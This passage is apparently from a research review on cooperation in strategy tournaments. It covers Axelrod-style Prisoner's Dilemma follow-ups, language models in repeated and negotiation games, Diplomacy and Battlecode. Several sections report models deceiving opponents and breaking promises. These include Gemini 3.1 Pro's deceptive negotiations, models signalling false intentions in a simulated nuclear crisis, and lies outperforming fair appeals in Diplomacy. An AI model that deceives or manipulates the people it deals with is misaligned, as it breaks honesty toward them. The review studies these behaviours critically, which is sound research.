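Most other entrants finished within three places of their original rank. The large exception near the top was Champion, which dropped from second to twelfth. Its code failed to reset a counter between matches. Knight and colleagues used a corrected version but couldn't establish whether the bug had affected the 1980 result.

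Tit for Tat still won in 85% of cases when any one of 209 newer strategies was added to the original 63. It won in 61% of cases with three additions and 75% with four. Tit for Tat was hard to beat as long as the original entrants were the majority.

When all 209 joined at once, making 272 players, Tit for Tat fell out of the top 16. Borufsen's program did best of the original entrants, finishing sixteenth with an average of 2.735 points a move, compared with the winner's 2.802. Algorithms, rather than people, had tuned eleven of the top 16. The leaders cooperated with each other but exploited weaker players.

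Mistakes hurt Tit for Tat even against the original entrants. If one of two Tit for Tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, and they keep taking turns to defect. When Knight and colleagues reversed 1% of moves at random, the average cooperation rate fell from 75% to 65%. Borufsen's program fell to tenth but still finished ahead of Tit for Tat. They point out that the comparison is a little unfair, since the entrants would probably have prepared for errors if the rules had mentioned them.

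Axelrod's five lessons survive these changes unequally:

| Axelrod's lesson | In larger or noisier fields |
|---|---|
| Never defect first | Holds in long matches without errors |
| Answer defection | Holds, especially in short matches |
| Forgive | Holds, and errors call for more generosity |
| Don't be envious | Fails: the winners took advantage of weak players |
| Be simple | Fails: most of the leaders were complicated |

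Knight and colleagues add a lesson that Axelrod didn't draw, that a player should cooperate as much as the other entrants do. Builders can follow it only if they have some idea of who else will enter.

### Language models among the classical strategies

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) put language models into fields of this kind. Most of their tournaments began with 24 players: two copies each of ten classical strategies, a Google model and an OpenAI model. After each of the first four rounds of matches, strategies that had scored well gained copies and those that had scored poorly lost them. Before every move, the prompt gave the model the payoffs, the history of the match and the chance that the match would end after that move.

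That chance was 10%, 25% or 75%, so w was 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25. The first two values are above both thresholds, although the margin at 0.75 is small: defecting once against Tit for Tat gains 2 points and then loses an expected 2.25. At 0.25, no retaliation is severe enough to deter defection, because the expected number of further rounds is only a third. Even if the opponent defects in all of them, the expected loss is two-thirds of a point, which is less than the 2 points gained, so a player trying to maximize its score should defect.

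| Chance of ending | w | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini adjusted to the changing conditions, but GPT-4o mini didn't. GPT-4o mini had no need to change between the first two conditions, since cooperation could last in both. Its mistake was to cooperate more than ever in the third, and it had disappeared from the population by the third round of matches. One of its explanations included the 75% chance of the match ending, but it still cooperated, to "foster trust". Gemini finished with 16 of the 24 places in the population. The other eight went to Suspicious Tit for Tat, which opens with a defection and so plays almost identically to Gemini when most matches last a single round.

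The cooperation rates are better evidence than the final populations, because Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once. They also rounded the number of copies to whole players. A strategy with two copies had to score about 12% above average to gain a third, so small advantages often had no effect. With the newer models and a 25% chance of ending, the population didn't change at all. Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret this as a balance between cooperation and exploitation, but the rounding could also have caused it.

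Another tournament, in which each match had a 10% chance of ending after each round, added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. All three models cooperated more than 92% of the time overall, but less often in the round after an opponent had defected against them, when Claude cooperated 63% of the time, GPT-4o mini 47% and Gemini 9%. Each model started with four copies, and Gemini ended with six, Claude with five and GPT-4o mini with three. Claude didn't play in the tournaments with shorter matches, so the study doesn't show whether it would have adjusted to them.

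Language models also do well against many more opponents when matches are long. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that language models matched or beat the best of 240 classical strategies in a tournament.

### Newer models that write whole strategies

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) used a different method to test four newer models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Instead of choosing moves, each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in plain language and then turned them into code. The 75 programs played each other in matches of 1,000 rounds.

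The scores then drove a simulated evolution in a population of 12 players, each with one of the three attitudes. The population changed one player at a time, and attitudes that scored well were more likely to spread. Each run stopped when all 12 players had the same attitude. There were 500 runs for every combination of model, prompt and starting population. In the "noisy" runs, each move had a 10% chance of flipping.

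| Starting players (aggressive / cooperative / neutral) | Noise | Runs that ended all aggressive | Expected if scores didn't matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 / 4 / 4 | None | 2–27% | 33% |
| 4 / 4 / 4 | 10% | 14–40% | 33% |
| 8 / 2 / 2 | None | 12–65% | 67% |
| 8 / 2 / 2 | 10% | 52–77% | 67% |

The ranges cover twelve combinations, the four models each prompted in three ways. In the balanced population without noise, cooperation was the most common outcome in ten of the twelve, reaching 70% in one combination with GPT-5.4 Mini. Noise helped aggressive strategies in all twelve. When aggressive players also began in the majority, they did better than chance in three combinations, two with Gemini 2.5 Flash and one with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

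Zúñiga Bolívar's term for the general pattern, a cooperative bias, overstates the result, because the prompt told each model which attitude to write for. The experiment compares the quality of a model's cooperative and aggressive programs and doesn't show which kind it would choose. In a match of 1,000 rounds, programs that cooperate with each other and retaliate against defectors should do well, whoever writes them. The models' aggressive programs were also often poor. When the models criticised and rewrote their own strategies, the earnings of Claude's aggressive programs rose from 61% to 91% of those of its cooperative ones, and all-aggressive endings in the balanced population rose from 2% to 23%.

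The count of ten out of twelve is also fragile, because neutral programs cooperated almost fully with cooperative ones and the two attitudes often nearly tied. One of the two exceptions, for Claude, was decided by four runs in 500. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), a follow-up on four Chinese models, removed another source of doubt by having a single model, GPT-5.4 Mini, convert every strategy into code. Cooperation then led in six of twelve combinations, but in nine with a different converter. All-aggressive endings stayed at or below 23% in the balanced population without noise, so the low rate of aggressive takeover is the more reliable finding.

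### Rivalry between groups

Two experiments ask what makes players more cooperative in the first place. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, started from a theory about people, which holds that repeated contact and rivalry between groups together produce more cooperation than either does alone. They tested it with six copies of one small language model at a time, in three versions of a tournament:

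- *Repeated play.* All six met one another, and each aimed for the highest personal score.
- *Group competition.* Two teams of three met only their rivals, and each player aimed for the highest team score.
- *Both.* All six met one another, in teams, and aimed for high team and personal scores.

| Model | Repeated play | Group competition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
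| Phi-4 Reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

The combination produced the most cooperation in Qwen3 and Phi-4, but not in Cogito. Cogito also did worst on questions about the rules and the state of the game, so it may not have been responding to the tournament's structure.

The extra cooperation has a simpler explanation than the theory, though. Most of it was between teammates, and teammates who care about their joint score no longer face a dilemma. Cooperating earns the pair 6 points instead of 5 if the other player cooperates, and 5 instead of 2 if the other player defects. Teammates met in six of the 15 matches in the combined version and in none under group competition alone. Compared with repeated play, first-round cooperation with unknown opponents also rose, from 27% to 39% for Qwen3 and from 29% to 43% for Phi-4, but an unknown opponent could be a teammate.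 Separating rivalry from these effects would require keeping the pairings and the stated goals the same and varying only the competition between teams.

### Training against a mixture of opponents

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained small neural networks from scratch to play 100-round matches. Each network was given the whole history of the match. In half of its matches, it played another network that was also learning. In the other half, it played a fixed strategy with five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. Nobody told the network which kind of opponent it had.

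Networks trained this way came to cooperate with each other. They ended up defecting against each other when the researchers left out the fixed opponents, or when they kept the mixture but told each network who its opponent was.

It seems odd that random opponents should teach cooperation, so the researchers took the process apart:

1. They trained a network only on the random strategies. It learned to work out its opponent during a match and switch to the best response.
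2. They froze that network and trained a new one against it. The newcomer discovered that it could steer an opponent that adapts, and it got the frozen network to cooperate on unequal terms while taking the larger share of the points.
3. They trained two such exploiters against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperating, and both ended up doing so.

A network that can already identify its opponent doesn't need to respond to the opponent's moves. The opponent can't influence how the network plays, so it gains nothing by cooperating.

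The result held across ten random starts and two learning algorithms. It also fits the MindGames organisers' suspicion that narrow training data pushed one team's agents towards constant defection. Weis and colleagues suggest that large language models could learn to cooperate in the same way, because these models also adapt to what they have just read and train on varied material. This remains a conjecture because the researchers tested only small networks on one game.

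### Which rules sustain cooperation

Platform operators usually can't retrain the agents on their platforms, but they can change the rules under which the agents interact. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several such rules with the same six players: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each player had instructions to maximise its own points. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma and three others with the same tension.

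In single games with no extra rules, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. This doesn't contradict the high cooperation rates in repeated matches, since w is zero in a single game. The researchers then added one rule at a time:

- *Repetition.* The same players meet again with probability 0.8 and see the last three rounds.
- *Reputation.* Players get a new partner each round and see that partner's recent record. A fuller version also shows the records of the partner's earlier partners.
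- *Mediation.* A player can hand its decision to a mediator, whose published plan depends on who else has done so.
- *Contracts.* Players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does. If a defector has to pay a cooperating partner 2 points, for instance, cooperating becomes the better move in *CoopEval*'s version of the dilemma.

The players proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them. In the scores below, 0 is what everyone gets if all defect and 1 is what they get if all cooperate. The last column comes from a simulated population in which better-scoring models gradually replaced the others.

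| Rule | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, simple | 0.321 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller | 0.227 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of these rules can support full cooperation between rational players, provided that further rounds are likely enough when the rule relies on them. The gaps in the first column therefore show differences in how well these models used the rules. A contract changes the payoffs openly, whereas a reputation system requires a player to interpret another player's history. The models did this badly, cooperating less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record.

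Selection lowered scores when there were no rules, because it removed GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection raised scores almost to the maximum, because models that used the rule well replaced those that didn't. A competitive environment can favour cooperation if its rules reward cooperation. These final scores reflect only the models that took over, so they don't forecast how a mixed group of strangers would score, and the first column is closer to that.

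In *CoopEval*, changing the chance of another round to 0.7 or 0.9 made little difference to cooperation under repetition. The payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 put both thresholds for lasting cooperation at 1/2, so cooperation could last at all three values tested. The result therefore needn't mean that the players failed to reason about the future. A test with values on both sides of 1/2 would be more informative.

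The ranking also depends on details of the design. Tewolde cautions in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the study tried only one or two versions of each rule. The reputation systems, for example, gave players no way to agree on what counted as bad behaviour. Contracts also had an advantage because the software enforced them.

### Are the models reciting a famous game?

The Prisoner's Dilemma and Axelrod's results are discussed in many books and web pages, so a language model might cooperate because it recognises the game and was trained on text reporting that Tit for Tat wins. Tewolde and colleagues found that their models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and suspect that the game's simplicity or its frequency in the training text may be the reason.

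Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the language models were not reciting strategies from their training text. The matches had uncertain lengths, and some were between language models, a kind of contest with little literature to copy. The models wrote nearly 32,000 explanations of their moves, and most of those in a sample discussed the opponent's behaviour or the chance of the match ending. Models presumably trained on much the same text also played differently. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) also reports such differences between providers and between generations of models.

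This evidence rules out the simplest form of recitation, in which a model repeats one memorised way of playing, but it doesn't rule out much more. "Defect when the game is nearly over" is also a textbook rule, and Gemini may have been applying it when it changed its play. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, models responded within a few rounds when an opponent switched strategy mid-match. That is impressive, but even Tit for Tat, which just copies the opponent's last move, responds within one round.

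A better test is to change things that shouldn't matter and see whether the behaviour changes. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, did this with twelve open models in five games, including a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In one extreme case, listing the two actions in the opposite order cut a model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Across all the games, presenting the same information differently changed behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changing the content, such as the character a model was asked to play, changed it in 56 of 111. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) also found that the framing of the instructions affected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma in four models. This sensitivity shows that something besides the payoffs influences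 a model's choices, though it doesn't prove that the model is reciting.

The reverse test changes the payoffs so that the well-known answer becomes wrong. Bin Tareaf tried this in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Normally a rejection leaves both with nothing. In the altered version, the player who rejects gets 40 points, so that player should turn down any lower offer. Only one of the twelve models set the right minimum, and it was the only one trained for reasoning. The models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and this was a different game, so the result may not apply to leading models in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

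Disguising the game gives more direct evidence about stronger models. In one of Zúñiga Bolívar's three prompts, the model wrote strategies for a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation, without game-theory vocabulary, and then adapted them to the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the balanced population without noise, cooperation was still the most common outcome for all four models. But all-aggressive outcomes rose from 2% to 24% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2% to 12% for GPT-5.4 Mini, from 14% to 19% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 2% to 5% for Claude. The disguise changed the task in other ways too, so familiarity with the game may explain only part of the rise. Even so, a model's strategies would probably be less cooperative in a dispute that isn't presented as a Prisoner's Dilemma than in a game it can recognise.

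## Do players keep their agreements when they can negotiate and betray?

The programs in Axelrod's tournaments could communicate only through their moves. Many other games let players talk, so they can propose a truce, promise troops or plan an attack on a third player. Usually nothing forces them to keep these agreements. Game theorists call such messages *cheap talk* because they are not binding and sending them doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff.

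Whether a promise is worth believing depends on the game. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise to cooperate should not be believed, since a selfish player earns more by defecting whatever it has said. In the Stag Hunt, two players who hunt a stag together get 4 points each, a player who hunts a hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and a player who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. If your partner believes your promise to hunt the stag, it will hunt the stag too, and you then earn 4 points by keeping your word instead of 3 by breaking it.

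In games with three or more players, alliances can make sense even if only one player can win, because two allies can both gain at the expense of the rest. But their interests match only for a while. The threat of retaliation helps hold an alliance together, as it does in repeated dilemmas, but this threat weakens as the game nears its end.

### The Concordia contest

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) analyses a contest that NeurIPS hosted in 2024. The contest attracted 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. Every agent ran on the same language model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the teams competed only on the scaffold. Agents described their intended actions in ordinary language, and a program called the Game Master decided what happened.

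There were five families of scenarios:

- *Reality Show.* Contestants discuss strategy and then commit to moves in small games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt.
- *Pub Coordination.* Friends with different favourite pubs try to end up in the same one, and a pub may close unexpectedly.
- *Haggling.* Merchants bargain over prices for several rounds.
- *Labor Collective Action.* Workers decide each day whether to strike. Enough strikers can win higher wages for everyone, but a worker who stays on the job keeps earning.
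- *State Formation.* The elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders. They also have to satisfy their own villagers and follow through on what they agreed.

The organisers tested each agent with unfamiliar partners in two ways. As a *visitor*, the agent joined a group made up mostly of the organisers' own players and had to work out how that group cooperated. As a *resident*, it played alongside several copies of itself, with a few of the organisers' players in the minority. This tested whether it kept cooperating with outsiders present, some of whom were uncooperative. For the final evaluation, the organisers used 14 scenarios and a set of partners that the teams hadn't seen. The leading entrants then played one another.

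The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale where 0 is the lowest possible score in a scenario and 1 is the highest. The average approached 0.9 in one scenario but was much lower in most others. Only five agents clearly beat a baseline the organisers called the rational agent.

Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the skills they thought it needed. An average agent's expected score was 10 to 20 percentage points lower when a scenario needed any one of persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion. The lowest-scoring agents were especially weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

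These skills are difficult because they depend on changing what others do. A worker who strikes loses a day's pay and achieves nothing unless enough others join. To enforce a norm, an agent has to respond to strikebreakers or defectors in a way that changes what they do next, and doing so often leaves the agent worse off. Smith and colleagues also found that agents got distracted, made selfish choices and lost track of their goals, and they attribute many of these failures to the underlying model.

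However, the labels are limited evidence of specific skills, because every family except Haggling carried the persuasion label, while coordination and following conventions each applied to only one family. A low coordination score may therefore mean only that the pub scenarios were hard. Several teams also reported much better results on the public scenarios than in the final evaluation, which suggests that they had tuned their agents to the public ones.

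Gemma 2 was a small model even in 2024, so 0.426 is a poor guide to what current agents can do. The scores also measure an agent's outcomes, which are only indirectly related to whether it kept its promises.

### Broken promises in newer models

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly with nine later models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played six one-round games in groups of three to five. Each model publicly announced an action, saw all the announcements, and then chose its real action in private. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios.

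However, the researchers wrote the announcements, including the model's own, so this figure isn't a rate of betrayal. Some of the announced plans were bad. In one game, players decide whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only if fewer than half of them go. If everyone has announced that they are going, a player that stays at home does better and harms nobody. Shi and colleagues separate such cases from selfish ones, but the 56.6% counts both.

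They argue that models that break assigned commitments would probably break their own as well. This seems doubtful, since a player that chooses its own promise can choose one that fits its plans. The games also had only one round, so keeping a promise could not earn a player cooperation later. The result does show that a public statement alone does little to constrain these models. In the games with two possible actions, they went back on their announcement in more than 70% of the cases where they could gain by it.

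Models also mislead with messages they write themselves. Payne (2026) reports in *AI Arms and Influence* that GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash signalled intentions they didn't mean to follow when they played opposing leaders in a simulated nuclear crisis.

### Cooperate to Compete

In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) designed a board game similar to Risk in which players make their own promises and face the consequences. Four players fight over 12 territories, ten of which belong to four regions. Each player's secret objective is to control two diagonally opposite regions, and the first to do so wins. Only two such pairs exist, so at least two players always want the same land, but nobody knows which players do. Players see only the territories they hold or border.

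Once per turn, a player can open a private conversation of up to eight messages with one opponent. The two might share information, plan a joint attack or agree not to attack each other, but nothing enforces any deals they make. A player can also help an opponent by placing up to two troops per turn on that opponent's territory, though this weakens the giver's relative position.

The researchers recruited 40 students and faculty members, who played 82 games, each against three AI opponents. The opponents came from six models, with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 among the strongest. The researchers then ran games between AI players from the same 82 starting positions, once with models assigned at random and once to test Gemini 3.1 Pro.

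| | People | Mixed AI players | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 73.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises of troops given, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Promises of troops received, per deal | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
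| Negotiations with deception | Not measured | 20.2% | 31.2% |

People bargained harder than the AI players. They walked away from about a quarter of their negotiations, while the AI players agreed to nearly everything. People also received more than five promises of troops for each one they gave, whereas the AI players gave more promises than they received.

The evidence supports the claim that people were significantly less reliable partners than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not the broader claim in the paper's abstract that they were less reliable than language-model agents in general. The gap between people and the mixed AI players could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43). To measure reliability, GPT-5.2 extracted the agreements from each conversation, and a program checked them against the player's later actions. GPT-5.2 also judged deception, partly from the private reasoning that AI players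 wrote down, a record that didn't exist for people.

Gemini deceived its opponents in more negotiations than the mixed AI players did, yet it kept more of its agreements. A player can be reliable without being honest, for example by keeping a truce while hiding that it wants its partner's region. Gemini also won twice as often as the mixed players, so a player can keep most of its agreements and still win.

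The researchers then changed one player's instructions at a time and ran games from 162 starting positions:

| Change to the player | Games won | Negotiations with deception | Agreements kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 21.1% | 70.6% |
| Can't negotiate | 12.3% | – | – |
| Stays with one partner | 16.7% | 7.4% | 77.0% |
| Asks for more in each deal | 30.9% | 30.3% | 63.9% |
| Seeks promises of troops | 30.9% | 22.9% | 69.6% |
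| Deceives when necessary | 32.7% | 83.0% | 62.2% |

Deception raised the number of wins from 36 to 53. But the player that simply asked for troops won 50 games while remaining about as honest and reliable as before, so most of the gain didn't require extra lying. All the gains came against opponents that accepted almost any offer, and they would probably shrink against tougher ones. They would also largely cancel out if all four players adopted the same approach, since only one can win.

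### Diplomacy between language models

Diplomacy is an older and more complicated game of the same kind. Seven players control the powers of Europe in 1901. They exchange messages, then all submit orders at the same time. The game has no dice, and armies are equally strong, so an attack on a defended territory usually needs support from a second unit, which may belong to an ally. A player wins by taking 18 of the 34 supply centres on the map.

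Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets ordinary language models play the full game, negotiation included. The model under test always played France, and copies of a small model usually played the other six powers. For four models, the researchers tracked France's promises through eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o identified and classified the promises, and another checked whether the next set of orders fulfilled them. The share of broken promises ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi K2, and it depended heavily on the type of promise:

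| Promise | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 | Mistral Small | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay neutral | 10.4% | 25.3% | 23.2% | 29.9% |
| Defence, such as a non-aggression pact | 18.9% | 34.1% | 28.7% | 49.3% |
| Join an attack | 59.8% | 62.3% | 78.1% | 61.6% |
| Support another unit | 65.8% | 74.4% | 76.0% | 71.8% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understood the strategic disadvantages of their promises, keeping the easy ones and breaking those that would limit their freedom. A simpler explanation for part of the pattern is that supporting an ally is harder to carry out than staying neutral. A player can stay neutral by doing nothing, but to support an ally it has to give exactly the right legal order in the right turn. In the main benchmark, the game rejected 6–14% of the models' orders, and the paper notes that support orders were often invalid. Since the second judge also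 counted a failure to act as a broken promise, some of these betrayals were probably mistakes. The judging was also imprecise, since three runs of the judge agreed on 84% of a sample of 50 messages.

Non-aggression pacts are better evidence, because breaking one usually takes a deliberate move. The models differed a lot here. Kimi K2 broke about half of its defensive promises, while Gemini broke less than a fifth. Kimi also made more promises to join attacks, which every model often broke, but this explains little of the overall difference. If Kimi had made the same mix of promises as Gemini and broken each type as often as it actually did, it would still have broken about 48% of them.

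Agreements may also have restrained some players. OpenAI's o3 and Kimi K2 scored almost equally well with negotiation, but o3 scored clearly higher when the researchers removed it. They suspect that o3's good relations with the other powers made it reluctant to take their territory.

In a separate experiment, models playing Turkey tried to win over players that regarded Turkey as an enemy. Lies and apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. All the targets ran on Mistral Small, so this weakness may be specific to that model.

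A Diplomacy league could avoid some of the problems with judging by making promises explicit. In Softmax's *Cogplomacy*, builders write prompts, and Claude follows each prompt to play a power. Ordinary messages are not binding, but a player can attach a pledge that software can check, such as staying out of a province. If the player breaks the pledge, the software records a "stab" and marks it on the map. This removes doubt about what was promised, although a stab could still be a mistake in the player's orders.

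### Battlecode 2026: two allies and one winner

Battlecode, a programming contest at MIT, is a simpler case because the players are bots and the payoffs are exact. In the 2026 game, *Uneasy Alliances*, two teams of robot rats begin as allies against at least two computer-controlled cats. The teams have no channel for talking to each other, so the alliance is just the game's starting state. It ends permanently when a rat bites or carries off a rat from the other team, or steps on one of that team's traps.

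Each team has between one and five rat kings, and a team that loses all its kings loses the game. If both teams still have kings when the game ends, points decide the winner. Battlecode (2026) gave these weights in an early version of the official rules:

| Your team's share of | If the alliance lasts | After a betrayal |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to the cats | 50% | 30% |
| Living rat kings | 30% | 50% |
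| Cheese delivered to kings | 20% | 20% |

Each item is a team's share of the two teams' combined total. If one team did 40% of the damage to the cats, for example, the other did 60%. The two scores therefore normally add up to 100, and the higher one wins.

Suppose your share of the cat damage is D and your share of the kings is K. A betrayal takes 20% of the weight away from D and gives it to K, so your score changes by

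0.2 × (K − D).

A team gains from the change if its share of the kings is larger than its share of the cat damage, and the other team loses the same number of points. For example, a team that has done 40% of the damage, owns three of the five living kings and has delivered half the cheese scores 20 + 18 + 10 = 48 as an ally and loses to the other team's 52. If it betrays its ally just before the end, it scores 12 + 30 + 10 = 52 and wins, even if nothing else changes.

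The new weights alone often don't turn a loss into a win. If each team has one king, K is 50%, and a team with 30% of the damage and half the cheese loses 40–60 as an ally and 44–56 after a betrayal. But betrayal also lets a team win by killing the other team's kings. An ordinary bite does 10 points of damage, so killing a king, which starts with 500 points of health, takes 50 bites. Killing two cats, which start with 10,000 points each, takes 2,000 bites. Betrayal can also give a losing team more time, because the game no longer ends when the last cat dies. It continues until a team has no kings or 2,000 rounds have passed.

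Because the opponent can fight back, you gain by betraying an ally when your chance of winning a fight is higher than your chance of winning as an ally. Suppose you have a 50% chance in a fight and a 40% chance in the alliance, so you would gain by betraying. Your opponent's chance would fall from 60% to 50%, so it would prefer peace, but either team can end the alliance alone. If the numbers were reversed, your opponent would attack. If it makes no difference who strikes first, the alliance is stable only when fighting would leave both teams' chances unchanged. An advantage from surprise makes betrayal even more likely.

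A penalty for striking first would leave some room for peace. According to *Battlecode 2026 Postmortem* (Syed, 2026), the organisers later introduced a small one by letting the team that hadn't started the fight keep placing cat traps for another 100 rounds.

*Battlecode 2026 Postmortem* (2026), by Tanna, Lifland and Mao, whose team came second, reports that most games ended in a backstab before the cats were destroyed. Syed, who also reached the final tournament, writes that very few games ended in cooperation. Neither gives a count, and some of these betrayals may have been accidents, because rats can't see the other team's traps. Syed's first bot couldn't fight. Syed added an attack mode before the first tournament and later regretted not having thought more about combat from the start.

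The bots behave this way because the game has two teams and only one can win, which makes it zero-sum, unlike the Prisoner's Dilemma. Fighting the cats together creates no extra reward to divide, so teams that "cooperate" are still competing to do more damage to the cats.

Language models have behaved similarly in a two-player war game. *Age of LLM* (2026) reports 54 matches between 15 models, in which the players sent many diplomatic messages but accepted peace only once. Peace ended the match in a draw and the prompt encouraged players to pursue victory, so a player that expected to win had good reason to refuse.

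### Failure to cooperate, or a correct reading of the rules?

A broken agreement is a failure of cooperation only if keeping it could have earned every player more of what the game rewards. The Concordia scenarios mostly meet this condition because the organisers designed them so that agents had to find mutual gains to score well, so a low score there is a real shortcoming. Battlecode doesn't meet it, and a bot that never betrayed its ally would usually play worse without being more cooperative.

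*Cooperate to Compete* and Diplomacy lie in between. Two allies can both improve their chances at the expense of the other players, until one of them is close to winning. Betraying an ally on the last turn to win the game is correct play, but doing so on the third turn may turn a useful partner into an enemy for no gain. An overall rate of broken promises counts both kinds of betrayal together, and in Diplomacy it also counts promises broken by bungled orders, so it doesn't show how willing a model is to cooperate.

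Researchers could test whether breaking a promise was a mistake by replaying the same position. Duffy and colleagues have a tool that restarts a game at a chosen moment and plays that phase 30 to 120 times, which they used to compare prompts and methods of persuasion. The same tool could make a player keep its promise in half the replays and break it in the rest, then continue each game to the end. If the player finished better off when it kept its promise, breaking it was a mistake.

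They could also reward players for the points they earn, as Oesterheld would prefer, instead of only for finishing first. A player that understood the rules should then keep more of its agreements whenever cooperation raises its own total. If it still betrayed its partners just as often, the single prize for first place would no longer be a good explanation.

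## Do independently built players end up with different strategies?

Independently built players can still play alike because their builders study the same game, read the same papers and often start from the same code or base model. In the best-documented contests, separately built players have shared tools more often than strategies, but the result depends on how researchers measure similarity.

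### How to measure diversity

*Strategy diversity* is the degree to which the players in a field play differently from one another. There are three main ways to measure it:

- *By behaviour.* Researchers record what the players do, such as how early they attack, how often they cooperate or which openings they choose.
- *By code or outputs.* They compare the programs themselves, or the text that the players produce.
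- *By who beats whom.* They compare the players' results against the same opponents. Two players that each win 60% of their games are still different if one beats the attackers and loses to the defenders, and the other does the reverse.

These measures often give different results. Two programs that share no code can choose the same moves, and changing one line of a Prisoner's Dilemma program can turn constant cooperation into constant defection. Who beats whom is the most relevant measure for a tournament, but it takes many games to establish and misses any difference that none of the entrants happens to expose.

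### Why a varied field matters

A varied field tests a player better than a uniform one. If twenty opponents all follow the same plan, beating them is much like beating one opponent twenty times, and a serious weakness against some other plan stays hidden. *MINDGAMES* warns that many of the contest's trained agents seemed to learn to exploit the opponents they met in training, and suggests that fixing this would require a broader pool of opponents than any team used.

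Variety also affects how stable a population of players is. In the cycle described earlier, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a single C can take over a population made up only of A, because it beats every A it meets. In an equal mixture of all three, a newcomer of any of these types wins only half its games and has no advantage. Variety doesn't guarantee stability, since the three types can still rise and fall in turn, and a newcomer that beats all of them will still take over.

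### Chess engines and set openings

Top chess engines use few openings when they choose their own. The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) ran a 100-game test between leading engines, and 88% of the games fell under five of the 500 codes in the standard catalogue of openings. One reason is that many engines always play the same move in a given position, so the same two engines keep repeating their earlier games.

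Draws are the other problem. Strong, evenly matched engines draw almost 90% of their games when they start from balanced positions and have plenty of time. If 95 of 100 games are draws, the title may depend on three wins against two, which could easily be luck.

TCEC therefore chooses the first moves itself. The engines play each opening twice, swapping colours, so an unfair position favours each of them once. The openings become more lopsided in the higher divisions. Engines score a level position as 0 and usually give White 0.15 to 0.20 at the normal start of a game. Chessdom's *TCEC 28 Superfinal openings book* (2025) reports that most of the 50 openings for the August 2025 final, between Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, gave one side an advantage of 0.90 to 1.10, on the border between a draw and a win. Jeroen Noomen, who selected the openings, had both engines analyse each candidate for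 several minutes and preferred positions where their predicted continuations differed.

These openings reduce draws. *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025) gives a draw rate of 47% for the previous final, well below the 65–80% that TCEC describes as its aim. But the extra wins aren't evidence that the engines are more varied. If each engine wins with the favoured colour, the pair of games is level and doesn't show which is better. The results also can't show how differently the engines would play if they had a choice, because TCEC deliberately starts them from positions that few would reach on their own.

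### One program and nine gold medals

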